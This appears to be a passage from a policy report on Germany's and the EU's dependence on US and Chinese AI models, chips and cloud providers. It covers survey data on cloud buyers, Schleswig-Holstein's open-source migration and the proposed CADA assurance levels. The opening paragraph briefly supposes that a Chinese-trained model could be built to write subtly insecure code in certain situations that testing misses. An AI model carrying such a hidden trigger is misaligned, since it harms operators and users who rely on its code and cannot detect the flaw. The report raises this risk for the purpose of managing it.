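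Using a Chinese model to reduce dependence on the United States creates a different kind of dependence. Z.ai can't withdraw a model file already stored on a disk in Munich, and the file can't send data to China by itself. The remaining risks come from the training. Z.ai may have trained the model to avoid certain political topics or to write slightly insecure code in certain situations, and testing might not reveal this. An operator can limit the damage by keeping the model off the internet and checking its output.

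Z.ai and Alibaba could also stop publishing new models, or the Chinese government could forbid them to. German users would keep the old versions and fall further behind each month. A European model like Soofi S is insurance against that, even though it is weaker today. Developing it also keeps people in Germany who know how to train the next one.

### Chips, software and export rules

Every German project described so far uses US chips. For Soofi S, Nvidia supplied the network between the servers, the training software, the model's design and much of the data, as well as the processors. Deutsche Telekom says customers in Munich also use Nvidia's CUDA-X, Omniverse and AI Enterprise software.

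Some of these dependencies are much less dangerous than others. Nvidia has published the design and the data, so the consortium keeps its copies whatever happens. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, is a harder problem. So much AI software relies on it that moving to another manufacturer's chips means adapting and testing a lot of code, often with slower results at first.

Germany can buy replacements only if US export rules allow it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many AI chips most countries could import. It put Germany in the most favoured group but left out several other EU members, including Poland and Austria. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. German companies have continued to get chips since then, but a US government could still restrict their access even if Germany did nothing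 wrong.

A cut-off from new AI chips would do little harm at first, because existing chips would keep working, but German developers would quickly fall behind competitors who could still buy new ones. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

European chips are a long way off. The German government writes in its data centre plan that energy-efficient and trustworthy European semiconductors can hardly compete with quasi-monopolies. Ströbele Romero reports that the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act in June 2026 to support the industry.

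The French company SiPearl designed a general-purpose processor intended for part of JUPITER, though Nvidia supplies JUPITER's AI chips. The Dutch company Axelera has EuroHPC money to develop a chip for running models. Running models is a sensible place to start because it needs less special software and fewer fast connections than training them. A European chip could win customers in factories and hospitals long before it was used to train a model that competes with Claude.

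The German government's goal of having a European company *design* at least some of the gigafactories' chips is therefore modest but realistic. Meeting it would not make the supply European, because SiPearl has its processor made by TSMC in Taiwan, and US export rules can apply to foreign-made chips if the manufacturer uses US technology.

### Closed models

Building more computing capacity in Germany does not give access to models that their developers withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. Those organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic did not release the weights, so a German operator could not have run a copy even with thousands of spare chips.

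This restriction meant that a US company decided which organisations could strengthen their defences first, although there were good reasons for it and a German developer might have done the same. Two months later, US export controls briefly made Mythos and Fable unavailable, so German users also had reason to worry about the US government.

A German-run data centre improves the country's position in such a case, because users can switch to an open-weight model within hours if they have prepared for it. They would lose some quality but could keep working. The government could also negotiate with a US developer to run its model on German-operated machines, as Google's air-gapped software already allows for some customers. The developer would have to agree, and it could refuse to supply the next version.

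### How much AI computing Germany needs

Forecasts of demand for AI computing in Germany are high and not very reliable. The German government cites Deloitte's estimate of 4.8 gigawatts by 2030 and a KIRA study's forecast of 4.2 gigawatts as early as 2028. It notes that the forecasts lack detailed information on assumptions and methods, and says elsewhere in the plan that future demand remains unclear.

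The government also refers to a 2025 study by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the Berlin think tank interface. According to the plan's summary, the study warns that the market is moving exceptionally fast and that demand could change greatly in each of three areas: pre-training (the long first stage of training), post-training and running models. Considering these areas separately is probably more useful to a planner than a single figure in gigawatts, because they need different data centres. Pre-training a very large model needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips in one place. Models can run at many smaller sites, and older or cheaper chips may be good enough.

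The EU now seems to expect more of the second kind of work. When the Commission announced the gigafactories in 2025, it wanted them for the most capable models. But Ströbele Romero reports that in 2026 the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, argued that Europe should focus less on competing with the United States and China over such models and more on using AI in industry. Snabe is also chairman of Siemens, which would benefit from that change because it sells industrial software.

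On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen largely agreed, saying that Europe needs its own computing capacity, above all for national security, but does not have to develop the most advanced technology to get the most value from it. The call for gigafactories with 100,000 chips continued all the same.

Large sites can still make sense under the new policy. A gigafactory can run industrial models as well as train them, and it would let Europe train its own large model if US and Chinese developers withdrew theirs. But a car maker that wants to adapt an open-weight model to its own production data needs perhaps a few dozen chips for some days, and then enough to run the result. The Munich data centre can already provide that. It would help to know how many such customers there are before spending several billion euros on ten times as many chips as Munich has.

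## Whether buyers will switch to European providers

Almost all German companies say they would prefer a German cloud provider, but most use an American one and few plan to change. Bitkom has the most detailed figures. Between late March and mid-May 2026, its polling company, Bitkom Research, telephoned managing directors and IT heads at 603 firms with at least 20 employees. According to Bitkom's *Unternehmen wollen Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), a July press release, 97% of the firms said server location affects their choice of cloud provider. All of them would prefer Germany, while 51% ruled out the United States and 94% China.

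### A German location and a German provider

The 97% probably includes both firms that called the location of the data centres a must-have and firms that called it a nice-to-have, since the interviewers offered those two answers and "unimportant". In Bitkom's *Cloud Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same interviews, 57% call the location a must-have. So about 40% of firms care about it but would give it up for something they need more, such as security or reliable performance, which over 90% call must-haves.

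Buyers who prefer a German location do not necessarily prefer a German provider. A machine builder that wants its servers in Germany can rent them from Amazon in Frankfurt.

Bitkom asked separately about the provider's home country. It found that 71% of firms use US cloud providers but only 8% would prefer them, while 53% use German providers and 91% would prefer them. Firms could name several countries, and many use more than one provider. These answers show that firms also want German providers, but the July figure on location is not evidence of this. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, used that figure to call for competitive electricity prices, faster grid connections and quicker permits. These would also help the hyperscalers. Both their German subsidiaries and their German competitors are Bitkom members.

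Bitkom's survey also doesn't account for how much each firm spends on cloud services. Bitkom weights the sample to match the official business register, in which small companies greatly outnumber large ones, so a firm with 30 employees and a modest cloud bill affects the percentages about as much as a carmaker. Large firms may find it harder to switch. The research institute ZEW surveyed 1,100 companies in the information economy in 2025. According to Euro Security's *Companies see digital sovereignty dwindling* (2025), 74% of the large companies felt very dependent on non-European providers or partners, compared with 60% of those with up to 19 employees.

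### What firms would give up

Firms give up nothing by stating a preference in a telephone survey, so Bitkom also asked whether they would use a cloud that processes their data only in Germany and protects it from foreign access, even if it had certain disadvantages.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Would prefer a German provider | 91% |
| Would accept at least one disadvantage | 37% |
| Would wait longer for new functions | 25% |
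| Would accept worse service or ease of use | 17% |
| Would do without some functions | 14% |
| Would pay 10 to 20% more | 12% |
| Would accept none of these | 58% |

The 37% is up from 27% a year earlier, and with about 600 firms in each survey, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The share willing to pay more rose from 7% to 12%. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), 85% of firms say Germany depends too much on US cloud providers, up from 78%, and 64% of cloud users feel US policy forces them to rethink their cloud strategy, up from 50%.

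But the question about disadvantages doesn't mention the provider's nationality. Amazon advertises its Brandenburg cloud in much the same words, so some of the 37% might choose it. Many would hesitate, since 87% of firms think that international providers' sovereign clouds lack transparency about data processing and access rights.

The pattern looks similar for AI, where 96% of companies would prefer applications from German suppliers but 64% are not prepared to accept any drawbacks, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026). Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), the release behind that article, adds that US suppliers are losing favour. In Bitkom's *Midterms* (2026), published just before the US elections, 59% of firms doubted the reliability of the United States. Despite this distrust, a German model that trails the best US ones would have only a small market if most buyers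 won't accept a worse product.

Companies' plans to switch are a better guide to what they will do than their preferences. A third of the companies that use a cloud have changed provider at least once, 20% intend to change in future and 43% do not intend to. Bitkom doesn't report how many of that 20% want to move to a European company. On average, firms ran 47% of their IT applications in a cloud in 2025, up from 38% in 2024, and they expect to run 58% there in five years. Firms are therefore moving more of their work into clouds, mostly with their existing suppliers, even though they worry about depending on them.

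### Why a worried firm may stay

A firm can share the general worry and still have good reasons not to move. Suppose it spends 1 million euros a year on a US cloud, and a European provider would cost 15% more. Moving would cost another 500,000 euros, which the firm spreads over five years. The switch then costs 250,000 euros a year. If a sudden cut-off would cost the firm 5 million euros, moving pays only if the chance of a cut-off is above:

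250,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 5% a year

The known cut-offs suggest a far lower risk for an ordinary German company. But the result depends heavily on price. If the European provider charged 10% less than the US one, five years of savings would cover the cost of moving, even for a firm that thought a cut-off impossible.

A firm deciding whether to switch also leaves out the risk to the country if many companies lose their US cloud at once. European providers could probably take in one company, but not thousands in the same week. No single firm has much reason to pay for spare capacity against such a crisis, and this is the best economic argument for letting the state do some of the buying.

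Companies may also have too little time to switch if digital imports stop. German companies could survive 16 months without them, according to manage it's *16 Monate* (October 2026). A year earlier, 57% of firms had told Bitkom that they could last a year at most (*Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität*, 2025). A company whose order system runs in a cloud account may not last even 16 months, and the best-documented German migration has taken much longer than that.

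### Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft

The northern state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's programs with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and run. heise online (2026) calls this probably the most ambitious open-source project of any German state administration. The state parliament decided on this course in 2020, and the government plans to switch 60,000 computers, according to an interview with the state's digital minister, Dirk Schrödter (Niemeyer, 2026).

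The state is replacing its systems one layer at a time. LibreOffice replaces Word and Excel, Open-Xchange and Thunderbird replace Microsoft's email system, Nextcloud replaces its file-sharing platform, and Linux will replace Windows. Schrödter (2024) scheduled the email move for September 2024 to September 2025 and expected the last old telephone systems to be replaced by 2029 because of existing contracts. There was no date yet for replacing the directory service, which stores every employee's login and access rights. The move to Linux has only begun, with just over 200 people in the State Chancellery using it by September 2026. The whole project will take about nine years, from the parliament's decision to the replacement of the last telephone systems.

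The finances look good. heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that the state expected to save over 15 million euros in licence fees in 2026 and a similar sum in later years, against a one-off investment of 9 million in 2026. The investment would pay for itself in:

9 ÷ 15 = 0.6 years, or about seven months

Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had moved to LibreOffice by then. The calculation covers only the spending planned for 2026 and leaves out earlier work and the time that employees lose. A saving of 15 million euros a year across 60,000 computers is 250 euros per computer. If an hour of an official's time costs the state 50 euros, five lost hours a year would cancel the saving. It would probably take more than that, because many computers have yet to switch, so the saving on each one that has is larger than 250 euros. Employees also lose less time as they get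 used to new programs.

How much time employees lose is disputed. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat in the state parliament, told the *Kieler Nachrichten* that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. Schleswig-Holstein's State Chancellery told parliament that some press reports about the email migration contained false or incomplete information. In an October 2026 study, just under half of the state's employees (49%) rated the switch to open source positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). That is a respectable result for a change that most of them did not ask for.

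The email migration shows the scale of the work. According to *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz*, a DigitalHub.SH presentation for companies, the state moved 41,500 mailboxes with almost 139 million emails and appointments. It recorded 2,000 incidents, or about one for every 21 mailboxes. Between January and August 2025, change managers, who help staff adapt, worked more than 16,000 hours, roughly equal to 15 people working full-time.

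### Where lock-in comes from

Most of the obstacles in Schleswig-Holstein were tools and habits that officials had built around Microsoft's programs. DigitalHub.SH lists Excel macros, Access databases, heavy use of the note-taking program OneNote and business applications that depend on Microsoft Office. A macro is a small program inside a spreadsheet. An official may have written one years ago to calculate a subsidy, and colleagues may still use it every day although nobody remembers exactly how it works. LibreOffice can open the spreadsheet, but someone often has to rewrite the macro.

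Members of parliament asked how offices should manage without OneNote. The state government replied in a paper of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag that it had never aimed to copy Microsoft's programs exactly. It said that Nextcloud can replace OneNote as a digital notebook, and that offices that had used OneNote to run complicated procedures should get specialist software for them. This is probably the right approach, but it means that replacing one program becomes several projects. The remaining 20% of workplaces still needed Word or Excel because of the same kind of technical dependence.

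Cloud customers get stuck in a similar way. A bank can copy an ordinary virtual machine from Amazon to STACKIT without much trouble. But if its programmers have used Amazon's own database, login and messaging services, they have to rewrite the parts of the software that use those services and test everything again. In Bitkom's survey, cloud users named lock-in most often as an obstacle to switching (59%), ahead of a lack of strategic need (49%), the demands on staff (45%), complex applications (45%) and satisfaction with their provider (43%).

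The EU Data Act removes one part of the cost. From 12 January 2027, cloud providers may not charge customers for switching, including for moving their data out. This will help companies with huge archives, but it will do much less for the bank, which would still have to rewrite its software.

Schrödter (2026) concludes from this that buying European is no solution if it only replaces dependence on a non-European proprietary provider with dependence on a European one, and that only open source solves the problem. He is right about prices and switching, but he underrates the importance of the operator's nationality. Open-source programs on Amazon's servers still stop as soon as Amazon closes the customer's account, although the customer could restart them elsewhere more easily than proprietary ones.

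### Buyers who stayed, returned or left

Denmark ended its attempt to replace Microsoft Office in the administration with Collabora in October 2026 because of incompatible file formats, according to WinFuture's *Kein Umstieg* (2026). Collabora builds on the same code as LibreOffice, which Schleswig-Holstein uses, so the technology alone can't explain why Denmark stopped and Schleswig-Holstein continued. Schleswig-Holstein had six years of political backing. It has also made an open file format its standard, which reduces conversions inside the administration, whereas a pilot project that has to exchange Microsoft files with everyone around it faces the format problem every day.

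Hamburg has so far stayed with Microsoft. The city wanted to leave in 2020 and was trying again in July 2026, with a package called openDesk as a possible alternative, according to Mehammer (2026) in *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft*, an article for the Norwegian site Digi.no.

Munich's city council chose to replace Microsoft Windows with Linux in 2003, and by 2013 the city had moved about 15,000 computers. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an expected cost of around 50 million euros. Staff had complained about slow systems and documents that didn't open properly, but consultants hired by the city blamed much of the trouble on how it had split responsibility for IT between departments. DigitalHub.SH reports the same weakness in Schleswig-Holstein, where central and local IT offices, the public IT company Dataport and software suppliers share the work and information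 often fails to reach employees. Any buyer who switches has to solve this problem, wherever the new supplier is based.

The International Criminal Court had a stronger reason to switch than price. After its chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, the Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, as *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025. openDesk comes from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German federal government, and combines several of the programs that Schleswig-Holstein uses, including Nextcloud and Open-Xchange. The Court has only about 1,800 workplaces, so the order matters mainly because of the reason behind it. Losing the account raised the Court's estimate of *p*, the yearly chance of a cut-off in the earlier calculation, from nearly zero to a level it could not ignore, but few companies have had that experience.

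The Schwarz Group is the most telling example among companies. Although it has its own cloud, it announced in November 2024 that its staff would use Google's office software, with Schwarz holding the encryption keys. It apparently found no European office package that was good enough at an acceptable cost.

All these cases except Schwarz concern public bodies, and all concern office software rather than large-scale computing. They still suggest that a switch needs a sponsor who stays in office for years, and that others follow once one organisation has switched. taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mecklenburg-Vorpommern announced that over 50,000 employees would get open-source systems, in cooperation with a neighbouring state. More orders from public authorities would fund better software, which would make the next switch easier.

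### Public purchasing and the Deutschland-Stack

In Bitkom's survey, 90% of companies said public authorities should rely more on European or sovereign clouds, and 79% said the state should be a pioneer. Three quarters also said political initiatives for digital sovereignty have had too little effect on their own firm so far.

The data centre plan's main purchase of this kind is the sovereign cloud platform for AI in public administration. It belongs to the "Deutschland-Stack", a set of shared technical services and standards that the federal government wants authorities at every level to use. How much the purchase reduces dependence on US companies depends on the tender criteria. If the government asks only for data storage in Germany and a security certificate, Amazon can bid with its ordinary Frankfurt region. If it requires EU staff and separate accounts, Amazon could still bid with its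 Brandenburg cloud. Only a condition on ownership would exclude Amazon, but a German bidder that runs Microsoft's software could meet that condition. To avoid lock-in, the government would have to demand open interfaces and a tested way of moving the whole platform to another operator.

In a survey by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026), 48% of companies named support for common open interfaces and standards as a priority for achieving digital sovereignty.

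Authorities can take their criteria from the BSI's C3A or from the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the European Commission published in October 2025 for its own cloud tender worth up to 180 million euros. The framework grades a service from 0 to 4 in each of eight areas, such as ownership, jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. A buyer can set a minimum grade for every area and then compare the remaining bids by a weighted total. The minimum grades matter more for sovereignty, because in a weighted total a provider can make up for exposure to US law with good grades in other areas.

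Both catalogues are voluntary, so a ministry that prefers to renew its US contract can ignore them. The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would change that.

### CADA's four levels

The European Commission proposed CADA on 3 June 2026, a regulation that would grade cloud services by four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, sets out the requirements in detail. The last column of the table applies them to the services described earlier. Its entries are estimates because auditors have not yet graded any providers.

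| Level | Main requirements | A US-owned cloud in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited security holes to a foreign state | An ordinary Frankfurt region could probably qualify |
| 2 | All operating staff in the EU; an EU security certificate; audits of foreign source code; measures against foreign access, interruption and sanctions | Possible for a separate cloud like Amazon's in Brandenburg |
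| 3 | Owned and controlled in the EU, or in a foreign country that the Commission has recognised | Excluded unless the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | EU control without exceptions; a "high" security certificate; no foreign control over the development of the software | Excluded, as is a German operator that depends on Microsoft's or Google's software |

Level 1 would change little for hyperscalers. The rule on security vulnerabilities seems to be aimed at China, which requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government.

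Level 2 will probably cause the most argument. A US-owned provider would need measures that prevent foreign access to data and protect the service from foreign sanctions. If auditors interpret this strictly, no Amazon subsidiary could comply, because a US court can give orders to its parent company. Under a looser interpretation, separate staff, separate accounts and a stored copy of the source code would be enough. Billions of euros in public contracts could depend on the auditors' choice.

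For level 3, the Commission could recognise a foreign country only if that country has an EU decision that its data protection is adequate, keeps its market open to European cloud providers, and has no power to compel providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The United States has an adequacy decision, at least for companies that have joined the scheme. But US sanctions law compels providers to stop serving sanctioned people, so on a plain reading the United States would not qualify.

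SAP owns Delos Cloud, so it could plausibly reach level 3 if Microsoft let auditors see its code. It could not reach level 4, because Microsoft decides how the software develops. STACKIT could aim for level 4 if it controlled every component. It is less clear how the law would treat open-source programs whose main developers work in the United States, though a provider that can legally change and maintain its own copy has a good case.

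### How a contract would get its level

Every cloud that a public authority buys would need level 1, with very few exceptions. Higher levels would depend on risk assessments by the member states and EU bodies. In outline, a German authority would go through these steps:

1. It decides whether the activity contributes to the "preservation of public order" in one of the listed sectors. These include energy, healthcare, transport and water, as well as law enforcement, border management and defence.
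2. If not, level 1 is enough.
3. If so, the state assesses the risks, using a template from the Commission, and sets level 1, 2, 3 or 4.
4. The authority invites bids only from providers that have reached that level.

A town library's website would stay at level 1. A hospital's patient records might need level 2 or 3, and a police database perhaps level 4. Covington's lawyers expect countries to set different levels for similar services. Germany could put hospitals at level 3, for example, while Ireland puts them at level 2. The Commission could prevent such differences by fixing the level for particular activities. The lawyers also expect some authorities to delay moving to the cloud until the assessments are complete.

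Private companies are mostly outside the scheme. Operators of essential services, such as large energy suppliers, could carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could later require some sectors to do so. CADA would have little direct effect on the machine builders and carmakers in Bitkom's survey.

A second rule would apply to the choice between qualified bidders. Authorities would have to give points for "Union added value", for example for research in the EU or hardware designed or made there. The recitals suggest at most 15 of 120 points. That sounds small, but it can offset a considerable difference in price. Suppose 60 points are for price, the cheapest bid gets all 60, and a bid that costs *r* times as much gets 60 ÷ *r*. If a European bidder earns all 15 extra points, a US bidder earns none and the two are equal in quality, they tie when:

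60 ÷ *r* + 15 = 60, so *r* ≈ 1.33

The European bid could then be up to a third more expensive and still win. In practice the gap in points would be narrower, because Amazon and Google would earn some points for their research in Europe and a European cloud that relies on Nvidia chips would lose some. If the difference were five points, the European bidder could charge only about 9% more.

### Too harsh or too weak

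The Commission's case for CADA rests on shortages of computing capacity in the EU and of European suppliers. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by its research service, describes these as consecutive stages of one value chain. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended such a law in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness. CADA would speed up permits for new data centres and create demand for European services. Creating demand addresses the complaint from Telekom's managers that they can find land and power but not enough reliable customers. There is plenty of demand to redirect, since the Commission estimates that the EU spends 264 billion euros a year on proprietary US IT products and services.

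According to the European Parliament's briefing, several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about access to the European market. Levels 3 and 4 do treat companies differently because of who owns them. An American provider could not win a contract at these levels even if its security were much better than that of an eligible European provider. The justification is that ownership is itself the risk, because it determines which government can give the provider orders. This argument is convincing for police databases but weaker for routine services, where the authority would pay more for little extra protection.

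Trade law probably shaped the proposal. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, the EU and the United States have opened many public contracts to each other's companies, but governments may make exceptions to protect public order. This may be why the Commission ties the higher levels to public order, although doing so narrows the proposed law considerably.

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) find that CADA is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. The public-order condition would leave about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1 without a risk assessment, and level 2 would still allow sovereign clouds involving US hyperscalers. They also warn that the levels could become upper limits, so a city that wanted more independence for an ordinary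 service might not be allowed to demand it.

The two criticisms are more compatible than they seem, because CADA would shut US companies out of a small part of the public market and leave most of it open to them. If the states put half of the remaining 30% of activities at level 3 or 4, the law would reserve about 15% of public-sector activities for European-owned providers. Those activities might include some of the largest contracts, so the share of spending could be higher. But the public sector is only one part of the cloud market, so a change of this size would do little to reduce the hyperscalers' 70% share.

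Irion also points out that CADA leaves hardware out of the sovereignty assessment, and considers this a gap because dependence on software and dependence on hardware are closely connected. For now, leaving it out is also necessary in practice, because no AI cloud in Europe could meet a requirement to use European AI chips. Requiring providers to disclose where their chips come from and how long they could manage without new ones would be more useful than banning non-European ones.

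Other recommendations would make switching easier. Irion and Warso want authorities to use several providers by default and to choose open source first, whereas the Commission only asks them to encourage open source. Both ideas fit the experience in Schleswig-Holstein. Using several providers costs more at first because staff have to learn each system, but an authority that already runs part of its work with another provider knows it can switch.

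### The negotiations and Germany's position

CADA is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. In November 2026, members of the Parliament were pushing for a law that gives Europe more control over essential technologies and helps its technology industry grow and compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Both aims support stronger preferences for European providers, but they don't settle the main dispute, which is whether level 2 should remain open to US-owned clouds.

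Germany's vote carries weight in the Council, but its government has sent mixed signals. In the data centre plan, it asked for binding requirements for European content, which go further than the 15 points in the Commission's text. But Wildberger has defended US sovereign clouds, and a strict rule on foreign software would create work for the government itself because of Delos and the reported Google plan for the intelligence services. Favouring European bidders while keeping level 2 open to US companies would be consistent with all of this.

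Even if lawmakers agree on CADA quickly, most of the orders it redirects would probably come close to 2030 or later. After the law is adopted, the EU still has to finish its cloud certification scheme, the states have to assess the risks, and auditors have to grade the providers. Existing contracts will continue in the meantime. Telekom, Schwarz and the gigafactory bidders, however, have to decide in the next year or two how much to build.
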